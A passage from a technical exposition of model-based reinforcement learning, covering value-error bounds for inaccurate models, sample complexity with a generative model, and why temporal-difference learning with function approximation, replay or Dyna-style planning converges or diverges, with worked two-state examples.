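The effect of reward errors on the values scales with the horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the effect of transition errors scales with its square. This is because a wrong next state can change the value target by up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the mistake can recur at every step. Per unit of error, the transition term is $\gamma/(2(1-\gamma))$ times the reward term, which is 4.5 times at a discount of 0.9 and 49.5 times at 0.99.

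The lemma's bound quickly becomes uninformative as the horizon grows. Suppose the discount is 0.99 and the model misplaces one per cent of the probability at each step, so $\epsilon_T = 0.02$. Most people would consider this a very good model, but the lemma guarantees only that the value error is at most 99, when the values themselves lie between 0 and 100.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the looseness of the lemma's bound to the way its proof compounds errors. If the model misplaces one per cent of the probability at each step, the proof adds another full one per cent every time, ignoring what was already misplaced. The total reaches 100 per cent after 100 steps and keeps rising, even though no more than 100 per cent of the probability can be misplaced.

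Their remedy is to track the overlap between the two processes' state distributions. The overlap of two distributions $p$ and $\hat p$ is $\sum_s \min(p(s), \hat p(s))$, which equals one minus half of their summed absolute difference. Both processes start in the same state, so the overlap is initially 1. From any state, the true transition row and the model's row overlap by at least $1 - \epsilon_T/2$. Each step therefore preserves at least that fraction of the existing overlap. After $t$ steps the overlap is at least $(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$, a bound that shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative.

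Now suppose the true value is the larger one (the other case is symmetric). At step $t$, the shared part of the probability earns rewards that differ by at most $\epsilon_R$. On the rest, the true process earns at most 1 and the model at least 0. The expected rewards at step $t$ therefore differ by at most $1 - (1-\epsilon_R)(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$. With $\hat\gamma$ short for $\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)$, discounting and summing gives

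$$|\hat V(s) - V(s)| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\hat\gamma}.$$

For the model that misplaces one per cent, this comes to 49.7 instead of 99.

Lobel and Parr use a two-state example to prove that no tighter bound is possible from these two error measures alone. In the real process, each state always returns to itself. The first gives a reward of 1 per step and the second gives 0, so the first state's value is $1/(1-\gamma)$. In the model, the first state gives a reward of $1-\epsilon_R$ and moves to the second with probability $\epsilon_T/2$, so its value is $(1-\epsilon_R)/(1-\hat\gamma)$. The difference between these values equals the bound.

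A discount of $\gamma$ works like a chance of $1-\gamma$ that the process ends at each step. The leak in the example adds to that chance, so the model's effective discount falls from $\gamma$ to $\hat\gamma$. When $\gamma = 0.99$, a leak of one per cent lowers the effective discount to 0.9801 and roughly halves the value.

Lobel and Parr also show that the older lemma's bound is the linear approximation of theirs for small errors. The value error can therefore grow with the square of the horizon as long as the misplaced share of probability is well below $1-\gamma$. As the share rises beyond that, the value error levels off.

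### A close model and a poor one

Neither bound takes account of signs, and these can matter more than the size of the errors. *Operator Splitting Value Iteration* (Rakhsha, Wang and colleagues, 2022) contains a convenient test case, a chain with two states, a fixed policy and a discount of 0.9:

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad r = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V = \begin{pmatrix} -5.18 \\ 0.18 \end{pmatrix}.$$

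Rakhsha and colleagues compare two wrong models of it, both with correct rewards. Applying the identity and the two bounds to both models gives the following results.

| | Close model | Poor model |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions from state 1 | 0.85, 0.15 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| Transitions from state 2 | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.3, 0.7 |
| $\epsilon_T$ | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| One-step errors | +0.24, +0.24 | +1.45, −0.96 |
| Value errors | +2.41, +2.41 | +2.58, −0.73 |
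| Tight bound | 4.66 | 10.95 |
| Simulation lemma | 6.75 | 40.5 |

The bounds in the table are 1.5 times the formulas above because the rewards span 1.5 instead of 1. Only the range matters, since adding a constant to all rewards shifts the true and modelled values equally. The values of any process with these rewards lie between −10 and 5, so no error can exceed 15, and the lemma's bound of 40.5 is vacuous.

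The poor model's transition error is six times the close model's, but its largest value error is only seven per cent larger. The close model puts 0.05 too much probability on moving to the good state from either state. This has the same effect as adding 0.24 to every reward, and that effect is multiplied by the full horizon of 10. The poor model overestimates the probability of switching in both directions, from bad to good and from good to bad, so its two errors largely cancel.

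Halving the error in one row can therefore make the values less accurate. Changing the second row of the poor model to (0, 1) reduces that row's error from 0.2 to 0.1, but gives it the same sign as the first row's error. The largest value error then rises from 2.58 to 6.92.

With a longer horizon, the ranking of the two models reverses. At a discount of 0.99, the largest value error is 35.7 for the close model and 13.1 for the poor one. Over a long horizon, the values depend mainly on the share of time the process spends in each state. The share spent in the bad state is 50 per cent in the true chain, 25 per cent in the close model and 43 per cent in the poor one.

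### Errors averaged over states

The simulation lemma needs the worst error over all states and actions, which no training loss measures. Luo and colleagues give a second version that starts from an average. It measures a row's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, which maximum-likelihood training reduces. Let $\epsilon_m$ be the average divergence over the data, and let $\epsilon_\pi$ bound, in every state, the divergence between the evaluated policy and the policy that collected the data. For rewards of at most 1, the value error is at most

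$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_m} + \frac{2\sqrt{2}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}.$$

Training the model better on the same data reduces only the first term. The second term comes from evaluating a policy other than the one that gathered the data.

The formula gives a very weak numerical guarantee. At a discount of 0.9, an average divergence of 0.01 gives a bound of 12.7 even if the two policies are identical, which is more than the largest possible error of 10. The formula guarantees an error below 1 only if the average divergence is under 0.00007.

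The second form of the identity suggests a better weighting, because it sums one-step errors over the states that the evaluated policy actually visits. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) proves a bound of this kind. If $\epsilon$ is the average divergence under that weighting, the value error is at most $\gamma\sqrt{\epsilon/2}/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is half of the first term above, with no second term. However, nobody knows which states a new policy will visit before running it.

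Dann and colleagues also rank what a good simulator could be asked to match, from the most demanding to the least:

1. the distribution of whole trajectories;
2. the one-step transitions in the states that matter;
3. the value of every policy of interest;
4. the value of the best policy only.

The third can hold without the first. Suppose a television in the background of a scene shows static. A simulator that leaves out the static is poor at predicting what the agent will see, but it gives every policy its correct value. The fourth is too weak for choosing actions. Among several slot machines, a simulator could satisfy it by valuing the best machine correctly and rating no other machine higher, which would still allow it to rate a bad machine as equal to the best.

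### Acting on the wrong model

Planning usually aims at a policy, and then the question is how much reward the agent loses by following the policy that is best in the model. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy in reality and $\hat\pi$ the best in the model. The loss splits into three parts:

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} = \underbrace{(V^{\pi^*} - \hat V^{\pi^*})}_{\text{best policy undervalued}} + \underbrace{(\hat V^{\pi^*} - \hat V^{\hat\pi})}_{\text{never positive}} + \underbrace{(\hat V^{\hat\pi} - V^{\hat\pi})}_{\text{chosen policy overvalued}}$$

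The middle part can't be positive, because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy in the model. Each of the other two parts is a value error for one fixed policy, so the loss is at most twice the bound on that error. The factor of two covers the case where the model's value is too low for the truly best policy and too high for $\hat\pi$.

In the machine example, with the breakdown probability at 0.5, the model undervalues "always fast" by 1.79 and values "always slow" correctly at 12. Its value for "always slow" is therefore 1.29 higher than its value for "always fast". These parts combine to give a loss of $1.79 - 1.29 + 0 = 0.5$, the difference between the true values of "always fast" (12.5) and "always slow" (12).

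Recent work uses the same three-part argument in other settings. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) first splits the value error into the part caused by the simulator's wrong responses in a given state and the part caused by its moving the population to the wrong states. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) considers a program that simulates each of several candidate actions for $H$ steps and scores the outcome between 0 and 1. The value error is at most $\epsilon_{\text{eval}} + \min\{1, H\epsilon_{\text{sim}}\}$, where $\epsilon_{\text{eval}}$ is the scoring error and $\epsilon_{\text{sim}}$ is the simulation error per step. The chosen candidate falls short of the best by at most twice this error, and by nothing if the best candidate leads the runner-up by more than twice the error. The overlap argument would improve this bound too. With 20 steps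 and a simulation error of at most 0.05 in every state, it would lower the simulation term from 1 to $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 0.64.

If the actions form a continuous range, the loss can be much smaller than the value error. The standard example is linear-quadratic control, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus noise, and the cost is quadratic in both. Steering a vehicle along a line without using too much force is roughly such a problem. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) shows that the certainty-equivalent controller's extra cost grows with the square of the parameter error. An earlier bound by Dean and colleagues, for a different algorithm, was linear in the error, which is weaker when the error is small. The 2019 result also covers systems where the controller has only noisy measurements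 of the state.

A one-step example shows why the loss grows with the square of the parameter error. Let the state be 1, the next state be $a + u$ for an action $u$, and the cost be $(a+u)^2 + u^2$. The best action is $u = -a/2$. If the true $a$ is 1 and the model uses 1.1, the controller picks −0.55 instead of −0.5. The model predicts a cost of 0.605, while the best achievable cost is 0.5, so the predicted value is off by 0.105. The actual cost is 0.505, so the controller loses only 0.005. With a parameter error of 0.2, the loss is 0.02, four times as much. The cost is nearly flat around its minimum, so a small error in the action raises it only slightly.

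The proof is harder over many steps because each control action affects all later states, and Mania and colleagues need new bounds on how the solution of the control problem changes with its parameters. The excess cost can scale with the square of the model error only when the error is small. If the real system drifts away from the target without control but the model predicts that it will settle there, the controller may push too weakly to stabilise it, and the cost then grows without limit.

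The machine behaves differently because it has two discrete actions. Any estimate of the breakdown probability below 0.3125 leads to the right policy and so to no loss, however wrong the values are. Just above 0.3125, the loss jumps to 0.5.

In *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) examine a related shortcut in nonlinear systems, where the controller treats an estimate of the state as the true state. The resulting policy is generally not optimal, but they bound its loss when the costs and dynamics are smooth.

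### Looking less far ahead

One-step errors add up over the horizon, so a planner with a poor model may do better with a smaller discount factor than the real one. Jiang and colleagues (2015) showed that the best planning horizon gets shorter as the model gets less accurate.

In the machine example, suppose the planner uses a discount $g$ while the operator's discount is still 0.8. With the wrong breakdown probability of 0.5, the planner calculates a value of $3/((1-g)(1+0.5g))$ for "always fast" and $2.4/(1-g)$ for "always slow". The value for fast is higher whenever $g$ is below 0.5. A planner that uses 0.4 therefore picks fast, which is the right policy, while one that uses the correct discount of 0.8 picks slow.

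This works because the smaller discount factor gives less weight to the consequences of a breakdown, which the model exaggerates. But if the breakdown probability really were 0.5, the planner with $g = 0.4$ would still pick fast, and the operator would lose 1.29.

The trade-off has a general form. With rewards between 0 and 1, the value of any policy at discount $\gamma$ exceeds its value at a smaller discount $g$ by at most $1/(1-\gamma) - 1/(1-g)$. At discount $g$, the policy loss is at most twice the tight bound. Adding the two, with correct rewards and $x = \epsilon_T/2$ for the misplaced share of probability, gives

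$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{1}{1-g} - \frac{2}{1-g(1-x)}.$$

For small $x$, the right-hand side is lowest at $1-g \approx 2.4\,x$, so the best planning horizon is inversely proportional to the model's error. If the real discount is 0.99 and the model misplaces one per cent of the probability per step, the best $g$ is 0.976, which gives a horizon of 42 steps instead of 100. At five per cent, the best $g$ is 0.883, a horizon of about nine steps. Below roughly 0.4 per cent, there is no reason to shorten the horizon. The guarantees are poor even at the best $g$ (82 and 96, out of a possible 100), so these results are reliable mainly for the direction of the effect.

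### How many samples are enough

When the model is a table of counts, its error depends on how much data the agent has. Theorists usually study the simplest case, in which a simulator of the true process (a "generative model") supplies the samples. The algorithm draws $N$ samples for each state-action pair, fills in the table and plans with it. Since it can query every pair, it has no exploration problem.

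This takes much less data than the simulation lemma suggests. The lemma uses the error in a whole row of the table, and with $|S|$ states, each row has $|S|$ entries and takes on the order of $|S|/\epsilon_T^2$ samples to estimate to within $\epsilon_T$. In the identity, the transition error enters only through $(\hat P - P)V$, which for each state and action is a single number, the difference between the average of $V$ over the sampled next states and its true average.

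Suppose an action leads to each of a million states with equal probability. After 1,000 samples, at least 99.9 per cent of the entries in the estimated row of transition probabilities are zero. The row's summed absolute error is at least 1.998 out of a possible 2, so it is a very poor estimate of the transition probabilities. But if the states' values lie between 0 and 10, the average value over the 1,000 samples has a standard error of at most 0.16, for the same reason that a survey of 1,000 people can estimate a country's average income.

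Each one-step error is an average over $N$ samples, so it shrinks like $\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(V)/N}$, where $\operatorname{Var}(V)$ is the variance of the next state's value. A crude calculation uses the largest possible variance, about $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, at every step. It concludes that an accuracy of $\epsilon$ takes about $1/((1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2)$ samples per pair. But the variance can't be that large at every step. The variances along a trajectory, suitably discounted, add up to the variance of the total discounted reward, and this total also lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Taking this into account removes one factor of the horizon:

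$$N \approx \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\epsilon^2},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. At a discount of 0.99 the sharper argument saves a factor of 100.

Azar, Munos and Kappen proved this rate for the optimal values in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2012), and showed that no algorithm can do better on all problems. It took longer to settle how many samples are needed to find a good policy. The obvious method, choosing the action with the highest estimated value, can multiply the error by the horizon again, which raises the power of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the number of samples from three to five.

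Another difficulty is that the planner chooses its policy using the same samples that determine the table, so the policy's modelled value is biased upward. Azar, Munos and Kappen dealt with this in 2013 by making the table accurate for all policies at once, which took a very large sample.

Agarwal and colleagues found a way to handle the dependence between a learned model's optimal values and the samples used to build it. For each state $s$, they consider a second model that is identical to the first except that $s$ is absorbing and gives a fixed reward at every step. The values in this second model don't depend on the samples drawn at $s$, so standard concentration bounds apply to those samples. With the right fixed reward, the second model has the same optimal values as the first, and a fine enough grid of rewards contains one close to the right one.

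Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended the result to every meaningful level of accuracy. Their algorithm adds a tiny random amount to each reward before planning, which separates policies that would otherwise nearly tie. According to Chen and colleagues, Zurek and Chen showed in 2025 that the algorithm works just as well without this step.

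All three results have the same rate, $|S||A|/((1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2)$ samples in total, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. They differ in how large the sample must be before the guarantee holds. The last column gives this minimum size, ignoring constants and logarithms, for a model with 1,000 states, 10 actions and a discount of 0.99, which has ten million transition probabilities.

| Result | Coarsest accuracy covered | Smallest total sample | Example |
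|---|---|---|---|
| Azar, Munos and Kappen (2013) | $1/\sqrt{(1-\gamma)\lvert S\rvert}$ | $\lvert S\rvert^2\lvert A\rvert/(1-\gamma)^2$ | 100 billion |
| Agarwal and colleagues | $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$ | $\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert/(1-\gamma)^2$ | 100 million |
| Li and colleagues | $1/(1-\gamma)$ | $\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert/(1-\gamma)$ | 1 million |

The smallest sample in the last row corresponds to $1/(1-\gamma)$ draws per pair, and Li and colleagues point out that below this order no algorithm can reliably beat a random guess. Lobel and Parr's two states help show why. At a discount of 0.99, a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a value of 100, but one that leaks with probability 0.01 per step has a value of only about 50. With 100 samples from the leaky state, there is a 37 per cent chance of seeing no leak.

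Unknown rewards hardly change these totals. Agarwal and colleagues note that deterministic rewards require one extra sample per state-action pair, and noisy rewards require about $1/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2)$. The latter is smaller than the number needed for transitions by a factor of the horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$. Their theorem also holds for any planning algorithm. If the planner stops within $\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$ of the model's optimal values, the policy loses at most a further $9\epsilon_{\text{opt}}/(1-\gamma)$ in value.

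Evaluating a fixed policy this efficiently does not require a model. Chen and colleagues prove that plain temporal-difference learning, with well-chosen step sizes and fresh samples from the simulator, also needs about $1/((1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2)$ samples per state. It stores one number per state, whereas a full transition table for the policy has $|S|^2$ entries. To find a good policy, standard forms of Q-learning need more samples in some regimes than planning with a transition table does. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem whether any model-free method can match the sample efficiency of planning in every regime while still using less memory.

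## Function approximation: when sampled states and model do not match

A table stores each state's value separately, so an update at one state leaves the others unchanged. The convergence proofs for tabular planning rely on this. Most problems have too many states for a table, so agents use function approximation, which computes values from a smaller set of shared parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. An update at one state then also changes the values of other states, possibly including the next state, whose value is part of the target.

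### A target that moves with the estimate

An example from van Hasselt and colleagues has two states and one weight, $w$. The states have features $x(1) = 1$ and $x(2) = 2$. The estimated value of a state is $w\,x(s)$, so the two estimates are $w$ and $2w$. From either state, the next state is state 1 with probability $p$ and state 2 otherwise. The discount is 0.99. All rewards are zero, so the true values are also zero, and $w = 0$ represents them exactly.

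With linear values, the temporal-difference update changes each weight in proportion to its feature:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma\, w\,x(s') - w\,x(s)\,\big]\,x(s).$$

Suppose $w = 1$, the step size $\alpha$ is 0.1, and the learner updates state 1 from a transition to state 2. The target is $0.99 \cdot 2 = 1.98$ and the current estimate is 1, so $w$ rises to 1.098. This also raises the value of state 2, by twice as much. At the next update from the same transition, the target is 2.17, and the gap between target and estimate has grown from 0.98 to 1.08. In a table, the target would have stayed at 1.98 and the gap would have shrunk.

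Updates at state 2 instead move $w$ towards zero, because the estimate there is $2w$ and the target is at most $1.98w$. Whether $w$ shrinks or grows overall depends on how often the learner updates each state.

The estimate in this example grows without limit because the next state's value changes twice as much as the estimate does, and $0.99 \cdot 2$ is more than 1. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder case in Atari games. Successive screens look alike to the network, so raising the value of an action on one screen raises its value on the next by about the same amount. The maximum in the Q-learning target then tends to select that action again. If the agent keeps replaying one transition with reward $r$, the value climbs towards a limit of $r/(1-\gamma)$. For a reward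 of 1 and a discount of 0.99, the limit is 100, which may be far too high.

Baird (1995) gives the classic example of weights that grow without bound. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as a star, with five outer states that all lead to one inner state. The learner updates all six states equally often, so the targets use the inner state's value at least five times for every update of that value.

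These examples combine function approximation, bootstrapping, and off-policy learning, which Sutton and Barto call the deadly triad. Off-policy learning means training on data from a different policy than the one being evaluated, so the learner updates states in different proportions from those in which the evaluated policy visits them. With linear value functions, any two parts of the triad are safe together. The *Survey* uses this to explain why TD-Gammon, an early backgammon program, succeeded where Baird's example fails. TD-Gammon used function approximation and bootstrapping, but its data came from the self-play policy whose values it was learning.

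### When the expected update converges

With several features per state, $x(s)$ and $w$ are vectors. Let $d(s)$ be the state-sampling distribution, the share of updates that start in state $s$, and let $P$ be the transition matrix that supplies the next states. Averaged over both, the update is

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(b - A w), \qquad A = X^\top D\,(I - \gamma P)\,X, \qquad b = X^\top D\, r,$$

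where $X$ has one row of features per state and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the shares $d(s)$. If $u^\top A\,u > 0$ for every non-zero vector $u$, then $A$ is positive definite, and with a small enough step size the expected update converges to the weights that solve $A w = b$.

The rewards appear only in $b$, so an error in the reward model can change the limit but can't make these updates diverge. An error in the transition model changes $A$, which can change the limit and can also make the updates diverge.

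In the one-feature example, $A$ is a single number. Writing $d$ for the share of updates at state 1,

$$A = (4 - 3d) - 0.99\,(2 - d)(2 - p).$$

With $p = 0.5$ this is $1.03 - 1.515\,d$, which is negative once $d$ exceeds about 0.68. The updates then move $w$ away from zero, even though $w = 0$ gives the correct answer exactly and is a fixed point of the updates. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives another two-state example with this property and calls the solution a repelling equilibrium. So the existence of a fixed point, even a correct one, does not show that the updates will reach it.

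Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in 1997 that the positive-definiteness condition always holds on-policy, when $d(s)$ is the long-run share of time the evaluated policy spends in state $s$. In the one-feature example that share is $p$, and setting $d = p$ gives $A = 0.04 + 0.96\,p - 0.99\,p^2$, which is at least 0.01 for every $p$ between 0 and 1.

Off-policy sampling does not always cause divergence. *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025) proves convergence when the sampled chain and the evaluated chain are both reversible and have the same structure, and the discount satisfies a condition. A reversible chain is one that, in the long run, moves between any two states equally often in both directions. The discount also matters in the one-feature example. If 75 per cent of updates are at state 1 and $p$ is 0.5, the weight converges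 for any discount below 0.93. If the discount is below 0.5, the weight converges for every $d$ and $p$.

### Why replaying full episodes is stable

Van Hasselt and colleagues state two propositions about where the next states come from. The first is that temporal-difference learning is stable if the learner draws transitions uniformly from a buffer of full episodes, each running from a starting state to the end of the task. The buffer's state and transition frequencies then belong to the same process, even if the agent's policy changed while it was filling the buffer.

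We can prove this by counting transitions. Let $n(s)$ be the number of stored transitions that start in state $s$, and $m(s)$ the number that end in it. Each time an episode enters a nonterminal state, the next stored transition starts there. An episode also leaves its initial state without first entering it. So $m(s) \le n(s)$ for every nonterminal state. Terminal states have value zero, so they drop out of the sum.

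Now take any non-zero weight vector $u$ and write $y(s) = u^\top x(s)$. With $N$ transitions in the buffer,

$$u^\top A\,u = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{(s,s')} \big[\,y(s)^2 - \gamma\, y(s)\,y(s')\,\big],$$

where the sum runs over the stored transitions. The product $y(s)\,y(s')$ is at most half of $y(s)^2 + y(s')^2$. Substituting this and collecting the terms for each state gives

$$u^\top A\,u \;\ge\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_s \Big[\,n(s) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,n(s) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,m(s)\Big]\,y(s)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1-\gamma}{N}\sum_s n(s)\,y(s)^2.$$

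The last expression is positive unless $y(s)$ is zero at every stored state, which can happen only if the features are redundant on the data. So $A$ is positive definite.

The convergence result depends on the buffer containing full episodes. Suppose the buffer contains only one transition, from state 1 to state 2 of the one-feature example. State 2 has been entered once and never left, so $A$ is $1 - 1.98 = -0.98$ and replaying this transition indefinitely diverges. Van Hasselt and colleagues say that the result extends to buffers that grow by one transition at a time. In such a buffer, at most one entry into a state lacks a matching exit, and the agent's next real step adds it. If the agent stopped collecting data before that step, replay could still diverge.

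The proposition covers only evaluation of the policy that filled the buffer, and most replay agents do more than that. Q-learning evaluates the greedy policy, and the count must then be over state-action pairs. Its target uses the action that currently looks best in the next state, which the agent may rarely or never have taken there. Such a pair can enter the targets far more often than the learner updates it, which is the imbalance in Baird's star. The proof also needs linear values and uniform sampling. Prioritised replay changes how often each transition counts, and van Hasselt and colleagues warn that this can make replay unstable.

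A stable learner can also be slow. Zhang and Sutton (2017), in *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay*, point out that a large buffer delays the effect of new experience. If the learner draws one transition per step from a full buffer of size $k$, the chance that it uses a given new transition within the next 1,000 steps is $1 - (1 - 1/k)^{1000}$, about 10 per cent for a buffer of 10,000 and 0.1 per cent for a buffer of a million. In their grid world, neural-network agents with buffers of 100,000 or more failed to find the best path, while one with a buffer of 10,000 learned quickly. Adding the latest transition to every batch removed much of the problem in the grid world but helped little in the Atari game Pong.

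### Real states with modelled next states

In the second proposition, the learner still draws its starting states uniformly from the buffer, but a learned model now generates the next states. This is ordinary one-step Dyna-style planning, and van Hasselt and colleagues show that it can diverge. The model may generate a state more often than the buffer samples it, so the counting argument in the proof no longer holds.

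In the one-feature example with $p = 0.5$, both states appear equally often in a long record of real experience. With $d = 0.5$, the formula becomes $A = -0.47 + 1.485\,p$, where $p$ is now the model's probability of moving to state 1. The updates diverge if this probability is below about 0.32. Such a model predicts moves to state 2 too often, so state 2 appears in many targets but gets too few of the updates that would lower its value.

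The table gives $A$ for several combinations. The true probability is 0.5 throughout.

| Share of updates at state 1 | Probability of moving to state 1 in the transitions used | $A$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 (correct) | 0.27 | converges |
| 0.5 | 0.2 (wrong) | −0.17 | diverges |
| 0.75 | 0.5 (correct) | −0.11 | diverges |
| 0.75 | 0.7 (wrong) | 0.14 | converges |
| 0.2 | 0.2 (wrong) | 0.19 | converges |

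The third and fourth rows show that model accuracy does not determine whether learning converges. Learning diverges with a perfect model when the learner updates state 1 too often, and converges with an inaccurate model whose error happens to match the skewed sampling. Van Hasselt and colleagues likewise argue that divergence comes from a mismatch between the model's dynamics and the state-sampling distribution, and that model error is only one cause of that mismatch.

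A small sample can also cause a mismatch, even when the model is perfect. If the learner has stored ten states from the true process, the probability that at least seven are state 1, which is enough for divergence, is 0.17. The probability of a skew large enough for divergence falls to 0.06 with 20 stored states and below 0.001 with 100. Replaying the stored transitions themselves would be much safer, because the observed next states come from the same run of experience and have nearly the same skew.

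In tabular planning, updates still converge when the model is wrong, though to a different limit. With shared weights, the same kind of error can prevent convergence altogether. But the proposition shows only that divergence can happen, not how likely it is for a large network trained on real data. Van Hasselt and colleagues stress that many systems outside the safe conditions are stable in practice.

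### Remedies and their costs

The second row of the table, with half of the updates at state 1 and a model probability of 0.2, is a convenient test for the usual remedies. With no remedy and a step size of 0.1, the expected update multiplies the weight $w$ by 1.017, so it doubles about every 40 updates.

One remedy is to generate the starting states from the model as well, by running it for many steps and updating every state visited. The sampling then matches the model's long-run frequencies, as in the last row of the table, and $A$ is positive. The model determines the limit, as in the tabular case. However, predicted states tend to become less realistic the longer a model runs on its own output, so the learner may update states that don't exist. Because the weights are shared, these updates also change the values of real states.

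The learner can also bootstrap less. An $n$-step target adds up $n$ rewards before it uses an estimated value, so the factor on that value is $\gamma^n$ instead of $\gamma$. In the test case, eight steps are enough to make $A$ positive. Lim and Lee (2025), in *Analysis of Off-Policy n-Step TD-Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, prove that a large enough $n$ always works for linear values. In their example, the two states have feature values 1 and 3 and are sampled equally, and every transition leads to the second state. When each round of one-step updates is fully solved, it multiplies the weight's error by $1.2\,\gamma$, which is 1.188 at a discount of 0.99. With $n$ steps the factor is $1.2\,\gamma^n$, which first falls below 1 at $n = 19$ for the same discount.

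Longer targets also bring the limit closer to the best fit that the features allow. But real $n$-step returns are noisier, and in a replay buffer they follow the actions of an older policy. If a model supplies the steps, it has to be right for $n$ steps in a row. At the extreme, the learner waits for the end of the episode and does not bootstrap, so its updates never diverge but have high variance.

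Gradient methods change the update rule. The temporal-difference update does not account for the target's dependence on the weights. Baird's residual-gradient method does, by directly reducing the squared difference between estimate and target. It always converges, but according to the *Survey* it converges to a different limit. When transitions are random, it also needs two independent next states from the same starting point, which a model can provide but a buffer usually cannot.

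Gradient temporal-difference methods keep the original solution $A w = b$ and approach it by reducing a squared error, so the sign of $A$ no longer matters. They need $A$ to be invertible, which Lim and Lee consider somewhat restrictive. In the one-feature example with $p = 0.5$, this assumption fails when the share of updates at state 1 is exactly 0.68. $A$ is then zero, and every weight has zero error. Other methods reweight the updates or add a penalty on the weights, but Lim and Lee note that these converge to a biased solution. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that most methods designed for stable off-policy learning are specific to linear values or assume that the learner samples along real trajectories.

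Deep Q-learning agents usually rely on a target network, a copy of the value network that computes the targets and stays frozen between occasional refreshes. During each frozen period the learner solves an ordinary regression problem, which can't diverge. But the refreshes can. In the test case, a regression that runs to completion ends at

$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{0.99\,(2-d)(2-p)}{4-3d}\; w_{\text{frozen}} \approx 1.07\, w_{\text{frozen}}.$$

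The factor is above 1 exactly when $A$ is negative, so in this example the target network does not change whether the weight converges or diverges, though it does slow the growth. With a refresh every 2,000 updates, the interval in van Hasselt and colleagues' Atari agent, the weight would take about 20,000 updates to double, so a short training run might end before anyone noticed the divergence.

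### Planning backward and planning only to act

If it is risky to use a model to predict the next states of stored states, the model may be more useful in other ways. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest two.

A backward model takes a state and predicts which state and action led to it. The learner draws a real state from the buffer, asks the model for a predecessor, and updates the predecessor's value. If the prediction is wrong, the learner updates a state that may never occur, which does little harm when values are stored in a table, whereas a forward model's mistake gives a real state a misleading target.

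Van Hasselt and colleagues tested this in a grid of four connected rooms, with a table of values and models learned from counts. Backward planning learned faster than forward planning, both when moves were reliable and when one move in five went to a random neighbouring cell. With reliable moves, the forward planner matched replay after 2,000 episodes, while the backward planner kept up with replay early on but ended slightly behind it. The backward planner may have fallen behind because a state's likely predecessors depend on the agent's policy, which changes during learning, so a backward model averages over outdated behaviour. With random moves, the forward planner never reached the best policy. They suspect this was because their model drew the reward and the next state independently, which can produce combinations that never occur in the environment.

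The experiment used a table, where updating a fictional state does not change the values of other states. With shared weights, such an update can change them, and backward planning can also diverge. In the one-feature example, suppose the buffer supplies both states equally often as next states, and the backward model predicts state 1 as the predecessor with probability $q$. Then $q$ replaces $d$ in the formula, and the weight diverges once $q$ exceeds 0.68.

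The other suggestion is to use the model only for choosing actions. The agent searches ahead from its current state, takes the action with the best predicted outcome, and updates its values only from what really happens. A wrong prediction can cause a bad action, but it never becomes a value target. It may even help, because if the model predicts a shortcut that doesn't exist, the agent goes there and collects the data that correct the model. In the four rooms, an agent that searched ahead in a learned model and used ordinary Q-learning values to evaluate the states where the search ended needed fewer steps the deeper it searched. A replay buffer can't be used to search ahead like this because it rarely contains the current state.

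### A model made of stored transitions

There is an option between a buffer and a neural network. *Organizing Experience* (Pan, Zaheer and colleagues, 2018) motivates it with two limitations of buffers. A buffer rarely contains several different predecessors of the same state, so it doesn't allow a systematic backward search. It also returns the action the agent took at the time, even if the current policy would choose another.

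The reweighted experience model stores a limited set of representative transitions, each with a weight. To predict what follows state $s$ and action $a$, it compares them with the start of each stored transition. The similarity of two states decreases with distance according to a Gaussian kernel, and discrete actions must match exactly. The model is more likely to draw on the most similar transitions, and it samples a next state and reward close to theirs. To find predecessors, it compares the query with the ends of the stored transitions and samples from their starts, so it uses the same transitions to predict forwards and backwards. Keeping every transition would represent the data more faithfully, but each query would take longer as the data grew.

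Pan and colleagues found that Dyna-style planning with this model outperformed replay in problems with continuous states, and that the advantage grew in larger and more random problems. If the kernel is very narrow, a query at a stored state and action returns essentially the stored transition, and planning becomes replay. With a wider kernel, the model can answer more queries, but its next states no longer come from the same episodes as the starting states, so the stability proof for replay doesn't apply. Van Hasselt and colleagues find the idea appealing but point out that it is hard to measure distance between states with very many dimensions, such as images.

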